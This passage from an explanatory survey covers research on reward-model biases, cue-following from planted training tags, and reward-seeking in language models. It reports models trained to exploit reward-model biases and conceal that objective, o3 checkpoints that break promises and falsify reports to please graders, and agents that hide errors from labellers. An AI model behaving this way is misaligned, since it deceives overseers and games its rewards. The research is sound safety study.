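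The search began with 20 topics, such as requests for a how-to guide or for agreement with a conspiracy theory. Several small and large language models answered prompts on each topic, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then examined the scored answers and proposed attributes that seemed to correlate with high scores. The researchers didn't tell it that they were looking for biases, to make it less likely to recite well-known ones.

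A rewriting model then added each proposed attribute to a sample of answers, and the search measured R(A) and J(A). It kept the attributes that best combined a high R(A) with a low J(A), and used a language model to write four variations on each. The next round tested the variations along with the attributes that were kept. Over five rounds, the search tried about 320 attributes per topic.

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time. On questions about political events and politicians, the search arrived at a strange preference in four steps:

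| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps from word to word | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

It began with a typo in one of the sampled answers. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with typos or doubled words, so neither was a bias in the required sense. The search probably kept them because the judge rated them so poorly, and its selection rule retains candidates that do exceptionally well on one of the two measures. A variation then replaced repeated words with repeated spaces, which raised the reward model's score. The search would have missed this effect if it had dropped every candidate with a negative R(A) at the start. The fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may mean little, since each step used a different sample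 of prompts.

Searching through hundreds of candidates will turn up some that look good by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the remaining candidates on new prompts and removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand. They then fixed a list of 17 before running a final test on unused prompts. In that test, 10 of the 17 met a strict threshold for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may be smaller real effects or products of chance. All 17 came from seven of the 20 topics.

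The search can describe a bias too narrowly. On questions about invented events, it found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with an unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader preference and tested an attribute they wrote themselves, specific but false detail about the event. Its R(A) was 2.52, which corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred the false detail in only 15.6% of pairs. Wang and colleagues speculate that such a preference could help explain Wen and colleagues' disputed finding that RLHF makes language models more convincing.

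The reward model's preferences also varied with the subject. Of seven kinds of formatting, it favoured only bold text on a broad set of 512 prompts, but on how-to questions it strongly favoured lists as well. An average over all prompts could therefore hide a strong bias in one part of a product.

To learn what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model's scores, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure". The first stage often proposed the right attribute even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when some sampled answers had the attribute and others lacked it. If no sampled answer has triple spaces, for example, the answers give no evidence of that attribute, and the search has to reach it by varying a different one. Five rounds of variation found more than a single large round with the same number of candidates, but the researchers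 ran each version only once.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter check. It trained a language model to explain why one answer outscored another, then tested each explanation in two ways, by adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring answer and by removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring one. In the best result, 65.3% of explanations passed the first test but only 48.4% passed both, so even a sensible-sounding explanation was more likely to fail the two-way test than to pass it. About a quarter of the explanations that passed the first test failed the second. GPT-4o, which had not been trained on feedback from these tests, passed both at most 38% of the time.

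In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) wrote each suspected shortcut as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so a computer can check exactly where the feature occurs and whether an edit has removed it. They looked for features that predicted the labels in one half of a dataset and again in the other, then edited them out to see whether a trained model's predictions changed.

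Of two text classifiers trained on the same data, one relied on nine of ten features and the other on six. In a sentiment task, the classifiers used none of the features that the search had found in the data. This is direct evidence that a model need not learn to use a pattern in its training data. For reward models, though, Ravuru and Srivastava only searched the RewardBench 2 data and did not test whether any model uses the patterns they found.

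### What else changes in a rewrite

A language model asked to add jargon to an answer may also lengthen it or fix an awkward sentence. Fixed templates largely avoid these side effects, since a program that adds spaces around punctuation changes nothing else, but most of the interesting attributes can't be changed with a template.

Bharadwaj and colleagues handle the problem by rewriting twice, a method called RATE. A language model first adds the attribute to an answer, then rewrites the result to remove it. They compare the scores of these two rewrites. Suppose jargon adds 0.5 points to the score and the rewriter's general polish adds another 0.3. The jargon version would then score 0.8 points higher than the original. If both rewrites are equally polished, the difference between them is 0.5, the correct effect of jargon. The correction is incomplete if the second rewrite adds more polish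 or leaves some jargon behind.

Wang and colleagues instead told their rewriters to change as little as possible and to leave even mistakes in place. For the final test, they used three rewriting models from different companies and counted an effect only if at least two of them produced it. One of the three also graded the pairs, including its own, and gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing but the intended attribute. In another check, a language model could usually name that attribute after seeing some of the pairs.

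These checks are reassuring about gross errors, but they can miss effects of the rewriting itself. To save money, the researchers used the original answer as the version without the attribute, so only one answer in each pair had been rewritten. If all three rewriters tidy up prose in the same way, the measured effect of the attribute will include the effect of the tidying. Some originals also had the attribute already, including 33% of those for one candidate attribute, praise for "vigilance" in people who believe conspiracy theories. Adding the attribute to such an answer changes little, so the test would understate the bias.

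### A judge with biases of its own

The automated search uses Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences as a stand-in for what people want, but language models are questionable judges of some attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three language models, including an earlier Claude model. The models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The models also favoured vague answers much more than people did.

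The search can find only biases that the judge doesn't share. If the reward model and the judge both favor flattery, for example, J(A) is above 0.5, so the search treats flattery as a legitimate preference and discards it. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how many biases a reward model has.

Wang and colleagues argue that the choice of judge matters little if the judge is capable, because people would also clearly dislike the biases they report. They removed candidates that did not seem undesirable and published randomly chosen pairs so that readers can decide. Probably nobody would defend triple spaces, but another of the 17 candidates was a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. In one published pair, the reply to a user who believes in chemtrails is a bare refusal, and the rewritten version adds this suggestion. Users would disagree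 about whether the addition is considerate or insulting.

Human judges avoid the shared blind spot, but they are expensive and have their own weaknesses. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study saw the answers on a particular screen and had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more critical of padding than ordinary users are. When a reward model disagrees with any judge, deciding which is wrong takes a separate argument about what the developers intended.

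### From the score to the policy

As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a policy may never learn a bias towards something it hardly ever writes, such as triple spaces.

A reward model's bias is more dangerous when it favors something the policy already does, because the KL penalty limits how much training can change the odds of an answer. Under the formula behind DPO, the best policy for a given reward multiplies the odds of one version of an answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Take β = 1 and suppose that one answer in a billion has triple spaces. A bonus of 0.41 multiplies those odds by about 1.5, which nobody would notice. But if one answer in ten about an invented event already contains false detail, a bonus of 2.52 multiplies the odds by about 12, and the share rises from 10% to 58%. These frequencies are invented,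 and real training doesn't reach the best policy exactly.

Best-of-N selection has a similar limit, because the reward model can pick only from the answers it receives. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 ordinary answers per prompt with each of their five reward models, the absolute correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10. The same models had changed their rankings by 7 to 34 points when the researchers made correct solutions much longer. Ordinary answers to the same prompt usually differ less in length than an experimenter's rewrites do, so the length bias is less likely to determine which answer is selected.

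Wang and colleagues still think rare biases are worth finding, because it is hard to predict which behaviours will appear during training. If a policy happens to produce a rewarded behaviour, it can start producing it more often, and each new example can be reinforced in turn. Neither they nor Fein and colleagues trained a policy to see which of the biases it would pick up.

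## Training experiments with a planted cue

To find out where a bias came from, researchers can plant a cue in the training data, train a model, and then move or remove the cue. They can also train a second model on the same data without the cue and attribute any difference between the two models to the cue.

### A reward tag beside the right answer

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) tagged answer options with rewards. Their example is the question "What is 2+2?" with the options 3, 4 and 5. In training, the 4 is tagged "(Reward: 5)", the other options are tagged "(Reward: 0)", and the model learns to choose 4. The label is correct, but a model could choose it either by adding the numbers or by picking the option with the highest reward.

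| Position of "(Reward: 5)" | Answer from adding | Answer from following the tag |
|---|---|---|
| On 4, as in training | 4 | 4 |
| No tags | 4 | None, so the model needs another rule |
| On 5 | 4 | 5 |

Most evaluations use questions without tags. On these, a model that follows tags when they are present and otherwise adds would get full marks, as would a model that always adds. Their answers would differ only on questions where the tag is on a wrong option.

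Jia and Wu fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Every training answer was correct. When the researchers moved the tag to a wrong option in 300 new questions, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Without tags, the same models averaged 72% to 78% correct, at most about 8 points below models trained on untagged questions. Those comparison models chose the wrongly tagged option 12% to 16% of the time in the main test, but up to 32% in other runs.

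The word in the tag barely affected whether the habit formed. Jia and Wu trained separate models with "Score", "Temperature" and the nonsense word "Florp", and all followed the tag at least 99% of the time. Following a cue like this therefore doesn't require knowledge of rewards or graders.

The habit also carried over to other tags. A Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" followed "Florp" 80.7% of the time, "Temperature" 54.7% and "Cost" 23.3%. The meaning of a word therefore had some influence once the habit existed, although the ranking of the words varied between models. The same training also led Qwen3 to follow star ratings in 91.3% of cases, invented reward-model scores in 86.0% and quality labels in 80.0%.

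In another run, Jia and Wu used a short descriptive elaboration on the correct option as the cue, instead of a tag that looked like metadata. When they moved the elaboration to a wrong option, Qwen3 chose that option 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model without this training. This cue is closer to the artifacts in ordinary data, where the better answer is often also the more detailed one.

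Jia and Wu also put the high-reward tag on every option, so it no longer singled one out. Qwen3 and Llama still answered 80% and 74% of the questions correctly, but Gemma answered only 37% correctly, even though it did as well as Qwen3 when there were no tags. The uninformative tags seem to have interfered with Gemma's ability to answer.

### How reliable the cue has to be

Tags in real data would sometimes be wrong, so Jia and Wu varied the tag's reliability p, the probability that it marks the correct option, while keeping every training answer correct. On science questions, Qwen3 followed a misleading tag 5.3% of the time after training with p = 0.5 and 94.6% with p = 1. On multiple-choice school mathematics problems, cue-following rose steeply near the top of the range. The researchers' fitted curves reached their halfway point at reliabilities of about 0.86 to 0.94.

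A short calculation suggests why the rise comes there. Let a be the probability that the model's own answer is right, and assume that its mistakes are unrelated to the tag's. When the two disagree, the odds that the tag is right rather than the model are

p(1 − a) / [a(1 − p)]

These odds are above 1 whenever p is greater than a, so a model does better by following the tag once the tag is more reliable than its own work. After training with p = 0.5, the models solved 81% to 87% of untagged mathematics problems, which roughly matches the tag reliabilities at which cue-following became dominant. Jia and Wu suggest another factor, that a rule about tags may be easier to learn than mathematics, but they did not measure the difficulty of either.

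With a perfectly reliable tag, accuracy on untagged mathematics problems fell to between 32% and 41%. An ordinary evaluation would catch this loss but miss the dependence on the tag in the everyday-knowledge experiment, where accuracy on untagged questions stayed high. The two experiments used different templates and training settings, so they don't show that mathematics is more vulnerable.

A small number of tagged examples had a large effect. When about 1% of the training questions had tags (61 of 6,000), Gemma answered 47.8% of wrongly tagged questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for a separate model trained without tags. With tags on 10% of the training questions, it answered 8.0% correctly. Each figure comes from one training run, and the two models' tests differed in size, but the drop is too large for that to explain. One batch of data with a leftover score field could be enough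 to make a model depend on that field.

### Instructions to ignore the cue, and DPO

Telling a model to ignore the tags hardly helped. With that instruction in the prompt, Qwen3 still chose the wrongly tagged option for 291 of 300 questions, compared with 296 without it, and Gemma chose it for all 300. Jia and Wu tried only one wording. When they also added an ignore instruction to every training example, cue-following stayed above 99%. That is less surprising, because following the tag still gave the right answer every time during training.

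These models learned by supervised fine-tuning. To test preference training, Jia and Wu applied DPO to Qwen3 with the same questions and tags. Each preference pair had the correct letter as the preferred answer and a wrong letter as the rejected one. The resulting models began to reason before answering and ran out of the eight tokens the test allowed, so the researchers instead checked which option letter each model scored highest as its next token.

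When the tag was on a wrong option, the model ranked that option's letter first 80.9% of the time at β = 0.05 and 61.9% at β = 0.1, compared with 99.0% after supervised fine-tuning. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, so it should depend less on the tag. The β = 0.1 figure is less reliable, though, because without tags the model ranked option A first on about three-quarters of the questions. Among questions where the tagged option was not A, the tagged option still came first 52% to 58% of the time. At β = 0.5 the model ranked A first on every question, so that run gives no information about the tag's effect. Jia and Wu did not obtain finished answers from any of the DPO models, and those answers might follow the tag more or less often than the letter scores suggest.

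It is also unclear how much of the habit came from the tagged training. A Qwen3 model trained only on general instructions, with no tagged questions, chose the wrongly tagged option 59.7% of the time. Training on untagged questions may have taught the comparison models to focus on the question, in which case the gap between 97% and about 16% overstates the effect of the tags. Testing the models before any fine-tuning would help, but Jia and Wu report no such test of generated answers on these questions. Some of the habit may have existed before fine-tuning, as with the reward models that ranked "Love" or "Freedom" highest.

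In an exploratory experiment, Jia and Wu replaced the tag with a sentence in the prompt. They trained models on ordinary requests and answers, with the prompt promising 5 reward for an appropriate response. At test time, the prompt promised 5 reward for politely declining a harmless question, such as what colour the sky is. All three models declined all 200 questions, while models trained without the promise declined none. Two of the three declined just as often when the training and test prompts both offered "florps" instead. The models had learned to do whatever the prompt said would earn points, which goes beyond picking a marked option. This could still be an exaggerated form of following instructions that involves no representation of a grader.

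### A model taught its reward model's biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring responses that recommend films or add chocolate to recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

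Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it, and three of them found the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways and examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to list differences between answers. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed.

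Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. They sampled several answers to each of many everyday prompts and had a classifier count how many of the applicable biases each answer catered to. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They held back five biases and removed every example in which one of them applied, so no preference label could have favoured those five.

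After DPO, the model exploited the five held-back biases more often, as well as those in the training pairs. It can't have learned the held-back biases one at a time from the labels. It had learned from the documents that reward models favor certain things, and training on the preference pairs made it act on that information in general. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone did not carry over to the held-back biases in the same way.

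A final round of DPO taught the model to hide its objective. In one conversation, the model had explained photosynthesis, giving its efficiency as both 3.5% and odds of 1:28, and then recommended documentaries. When the user questioned these choices, the version from before the final round replied that they came from biases in its reward models. The version from after that round replied that it simply found odds a helpful way to express probabilities.

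This concealment worked better than the original. Marks and colleagues got their model to reveal information about the biases in 1.2% of samples by having it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it continue a third-person description of "the assistant". Sheshadri and colleagues found rates close to zero with both methods for the finished Llama model.

The researchers had more success when they examined the model's internal activity. One feature of a sparse autoencoder became active when the model read the documents about reward models, and also when it showed habits that look unrelated from outside: quoting a country's population for no reason, adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the original Llama model, the same feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers are unsure whether auditors who didn't know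 the answer would have recognised its importance.

### When the cue is the grader itself

In the auditing experiment, researchers told the model what its reward model scored highly. A capable model may work out what its grader rewards without being told, and can then learn to satisfy the grader as one more feature of the setting. Developers can't detect this from behaviour alone as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

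In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership by changing the models' beliefs about those preferences. The team, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, wrote thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about preferences in programming style. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy moves towards the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's.

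The second preference is necessary because a model that read only about the grader might infer that the leadership shares the grader's taste and change its style to please the leadership, which could mislead the researchers. In early trials, the researchers saw models reason this way. The documents also describe only what people or graders reward, never how AI models behave, because a model could otherwise just imitate the models in the documents.

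The strength of the effect for a behaviour f is

gap = logit(rate of f when the grader wants f) − logit(rate of f when the other party wants f)

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)], and in each case the opposing side wants the alternative to f. Using the logit keeps the measure from levelling off when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, but on three of four tests it wrongly found that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 from Redwood Research that had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. On short tasks, the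 gpt-oss-120b version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The Kimi K2.5 version shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified model.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader on programming style against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little. The researchers considered several explanations for the rise, including that later checkpoints might absorb documents better and so magnify an existing preference for the grader. They concluded that none adequately accounted for it.

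Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can complete its programming task only by using it. In the documents, the grader and the leadership disagree about whether finishing the task matters more than honesty.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
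|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had trained on any documents, so the documents that favour task completion didn't make an honest model dishonest. The rate fell sharply, to 9%, when the documents claimed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after training on either set of documents, perhaps because reading about promises makes honesty more salient.

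In one hand-picked example, the late checkpoint's reasoning included a reminder that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, followed by the point that answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass. The model then broke the promise. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a much larger gap in the late checkpoint than in the early one.

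The trend comes from a single run of one family of models. In the first attempt to find it elsewhere, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It did not find the effect. This is some evidence that such training doesn't always make a model reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the method needs more adjustment.

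### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

The two results would also be compatible if reward-seeking depends on the kind of reinforcement learning a model goes through. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how traits spread during such training and arrive at the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is

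Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's weight, and a bar marks an average. If 10% of answers contain a verbal tic and training multiplies their weight by 1.2 while leaving the others unchanged, the share rises to 11.8%. After ten such steps it is about 41%. The tic can spread without earning any reward itself if it tends to occur in answers that do, which may be how the goblins spread in OpenAI's models. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked the traits of language models during training.

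Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The variety of training tasks could create one such pressure. Suppose a run reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one kind of programming exercise, they can reinforce a trick that works only on that exercise as much as a general habit of working out what the grader wants. If they are spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, only 10 attempts can reinforce each task-specific trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce the general habit.

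*Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training will make it dominate. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. This supports the logic of the prediction, but real training may depart from the model's assumptions.

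If the prediction is right, it complicates an obvious remedy for artifacts, which is to vary the training data. Variety makes any one screen, prompt format or tag a less reliable guide to the label. But every training environment has a grader, so a model can still gain reward by attending to the grader, however varied the data. One could test the prediction directly by training copies of one model on either narrow or varied tasks, with equal computing power, and comparing how reward-seeking they become.

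### From small experiments to production training

The weaker artifacts in ordinary preference data may matter more than Jia and Wu's reliability results suggest. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, for example, labellers chose the answer with a list only about two-thirds of the time. Jia and Wu's training answers were always correct, so a model could learn to outperform an unreliable tag, but preference labels are noisier. If labellers agree with one another only 63% to 77% of the time, as in the early RLHF projects, a reward model can't predict individual labels much better than that from the quality of the answers alone. By the earlier calculation, it could then learn to rely on a tag that predicts 80% of the labels. This is an extrapolation, because Jia and Wu did not train a reward model.

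They also did not measure how often real training data contain such tags, or test reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. Developers sometimes show models quality scores on purpose so they can later ask for high-quality answers, and a team could leave a similar field in the training data by accident. The model's resulting dependence on the field would do little harm while the field was absent or accurate. It would be more serious if users or web pages could supply the field, since anyone could then steer the model by writing a high score next to a bad option.

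Model size is another uncertainty. Jia and Wu used lightweight adapters for their main results, but strong cue-following also appeared when they retrained all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The Olmo 3 family, in which vigji found no reward-seeking, thus picked up cue-following readily, which is a reason to treat the two as separate problems. The cue-following models did not become generally ill-behaved. When Jia and Wu repeatedly asked them eight open-ended questions, a judge model scored thousands of the answers and flagged none as misaligned.

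The hidden-objective models show that a language model can turn general information about reward models into behaviour that no label rewarded. They are weak evidence of how often this happens by accident, because the researchers described the biases in documents and then selected answers that catered to as many of them as possible. A production model could learn about its reward model from published research or from regularities in its own rewards, but that information would be less complete and the pressure to use it less direct.

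The o3 experiment is the closest of these to production training, because the model's growing attention to the grader came from OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning rather than a planted reward. Højmark and colleagues planted only the beliefs that revealed it. Training on false documents may change a model in other ways, and they did not compare the models before and after on a broad range of prompts. Most of their tests were also short programming tasks. OpenAI's released models get safety training that these checkpoints did not, so they might behave quite differently in the promise test.

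## Theory: when labels cannot separate the intent from the setting

Jia and Wu's models could get every training question right either by working out the answer or by following the tag, so the data did not favor either method. Preference pairs can be ambiguous in the same way, and a short calculation shows which pairs would remove the ambiguity.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a reward model gives each answer the score

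r = a·q + b·z

Here q is the answer's quality, z is an artifact such as bullet points, and a and b are weights that training has to find. For simplicity, q and z are each 0 or 1. Only the difference between the two answers' scores affects the labels. The better answer leads by a·Δq + b·Δz, where Δ is the better answer's value minus the worse one's.

If the better answer always has bullets and the worse one never does, the better answer leads by a + b in every pair, where a is the weight on quality and b is the weight on bullets. Suppose labellers choose the better answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2 points. Weights of 2 and 0 fit these labels perfectly, as do 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. More pairs of the same kind would determine only the sum. The split matters once a policy writes a bad answer with bullets. That answer scores 2 points below a good answer without bullets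 if the weights are 2 and 0, but 2 points above it if they are 0 and 2.

Training still has to settle on particular weights. A common penalty on the squares of the weights would make them 1 and 1, and a neural network may rely on whichever feature is easier to detect. In both cases the training method determines the split, not anything the labellers did.

Now suppose that in 50 of 1,000 pairs it is the worse answer that has the bullets. In those pairs the better answer leads by a − b, and the log-likelihood that training maximises splits into two parts:

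L(a, b) = L₉₅₀(a + b) + L₅₀(a − b)

The 950 ordinary pairs determine only the sum a + b, so only the other 50 can separate a from b. If labellers care only about quality, they will choose the better answer in about 44 of those 50. That gives a − b ≈ ln(44/6) ≈ 2, so a ≈ 2 and b ≈ 0.

The standard error of each weight is then about 0.224. Another 950 pairs where the features agree would reduce it only to 0.221, while another 50 where they disagree would reduce it to 0.162. Because the disagreeing pairs affect the estimates so strongly, mistakes in those 50 labels can greatly distort the weights. If hurried labellers chose based on bullets in 44 of them, the best fit would be a ≈ 0 and b ≈ 2. The reward model would then score answers only on bullets, even though the better answer had won 84% of all 1,000 comparisons.

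Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function partially identifiable when several versions of it fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, they work out what different kinds of data, including comparisons and demonstrations, leave undetermined about the reward function.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) lists conditions from causal inference that would let developers treat labels as evidence of causes. One is positivity, which roughly means that every relevant combination of features has some chance of occurring. It fails if bullets never appear on a worse answer. Another is unconfoundedness, which the paper warns that preference data can easily violate. It fails if a hidden trait of the labellers influences both the answers they see and the ones they prefer.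 For example, the 50 unusual pairs might all come from programmers, who ask for terse code and also dislike bullets. The labels would then reflect the labellers' traits as well as the answers.

### Preferences and mistakes

The calculation assumes that labellers' mistakes are random. But suppose they value bullets by b points and also favour them by a further c points by mistake, because a bulleted answer looks like more work. The better answer's lead becomes

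a·Δq + (b + c)·Δz

No mixture of pairs can separate b from c, even if quality and bullets vary independently.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version. They describe a person by a reward R, what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since there is also such a planner for the larger set of observations.

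Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then construct three explanations that are absurd but very short:

| Reward | Planner | What it implies about a labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces the observed choices regardless of the reward | The labeller wants nothing |
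| 1 for each choice the labeller makes, 0 for any other | Takes the option with the highest reward | Every choice, including every slip, was exactly what the labeller wanted |
| The negative of the reward above | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Every choice was exactly what the labeller didn't want |

These explanations are short because each adds only a few lines to a program that reproduces the behaviour, and any explanation needs such a program. A fourth explanation takes the person's true reward and true planner and reverses the sign of both. It describes someone who looks for good answers and usually finds them as someone who looks for bad answers and usually fails. The behaviour is identical and the program is hardly longer, but a system that optimised the reversed reward would do the opposite of what the person wants.

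Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. This part is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest, since human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might contain something like preferences and biases anyway. But even then, the reversed explanation would be about as short as the sensible one, so we couldn't choose between them by simplicity alone.

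People guess one another's preferences all the time, which suggests that fairly modest assumptions are enough. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that such assumptions, which they call normative, can't come from observation alone. The Bradley-Terry formula contains one, since it treats every systematic tendency in the labels as a preference.

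In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well a neural network could infer both the goals and the faults of simulated agents under modest assumptions. The agents moved around small grids in search of rewards, and some were shortsighted or overconfident. The network learned from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers assumed that each agent planned the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed that each agent was close to optimal, so they started the network off as a near-optimal planner.

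Acting on the inferred goals earned 86.4% of the best possible reward on average. Methods that assumed a perfect planner earned 67.0%, and those that assumed purely random errors earned 79.7%. When the researchers kept the demonstrations but dropped the near-optimal starting point, the figure fell to 2.6%, so the demonstrations were almost useless without that assumption. The network was also an imprecise planner. For an agent with no faults, an exact planner earned 98.1%, about 10 points more than the network. No real people took part, and their faults may be harder to learn than those in the study.

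A later essay, *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), describes two ways this could turn out for real people. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases are enough for a system to make sense of psychology papers and novels, and it learns the rest from those. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled, and the system misclassifies them as soon as it goes beyond the examples. Current language models can explain most known biases fluently, which favours the optimistic case, but explaining a bias in general is easier than deciding whether it produced a particular label.

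### A stated reward as evidence

When the data fit several rewards, a system can take all of them into account instead of choosing one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to rewards that a designer writes down. They treat a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only for the environment the designer had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β·V)

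V measures how good the resulting behaviour in the training environment is under the true reward, and β represents the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then inverts this to give a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't mention it. The robot later encounters a map where 5% of the squares are lava. It considers a true reward that favours grass unlikely, because Alice's stated reward would then have been a poor choice. But the robot never touched lava in training, so true rewards of −10 and +10 for lava give the same V, and the robot's beliefs about lava do not change.

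Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot safe. If it gives equal probability to lava rewards of −10, 0 and +10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average will cross the lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of several plausible rewards, which for lava is −10, so it goes around.

Another version of the example closely resembles the problem with a and b. The robot has two terrain sensors that agree on every training square, so Alice's reward could equally well refer to either. On the new map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The cautious robot heads for a square that both sensors read as the target.

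In simulations, this approach made the robot enter lava much less often, even when it had no sensor reading specifically for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first assigned every square to a familiar terrain. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and that the designer's errors aren't systematic. Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

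Developers could treat preference scores the same way. If thorough answers score badly because the labelling software cut them off, their scores are evidence only about the software. Developers would have to record that the software cut answers off. They would also need a less strict rule than avoiding everything new, since a chatbot constantly receives new requests.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

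Developers sometimes know why their labellers make mistakes, because they know what the labellers couldn't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a labeller who reads a log of an agent's work, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then trains the agent to do work that looks good to this labeller.

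In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, and can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose that success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the installation 0, and that half of all attempts fail. (These values are invented.) If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or skipped the step, and so values the log at −3, the average of −6 and 0.

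| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. It would teach the agent to show them only if the labeller thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

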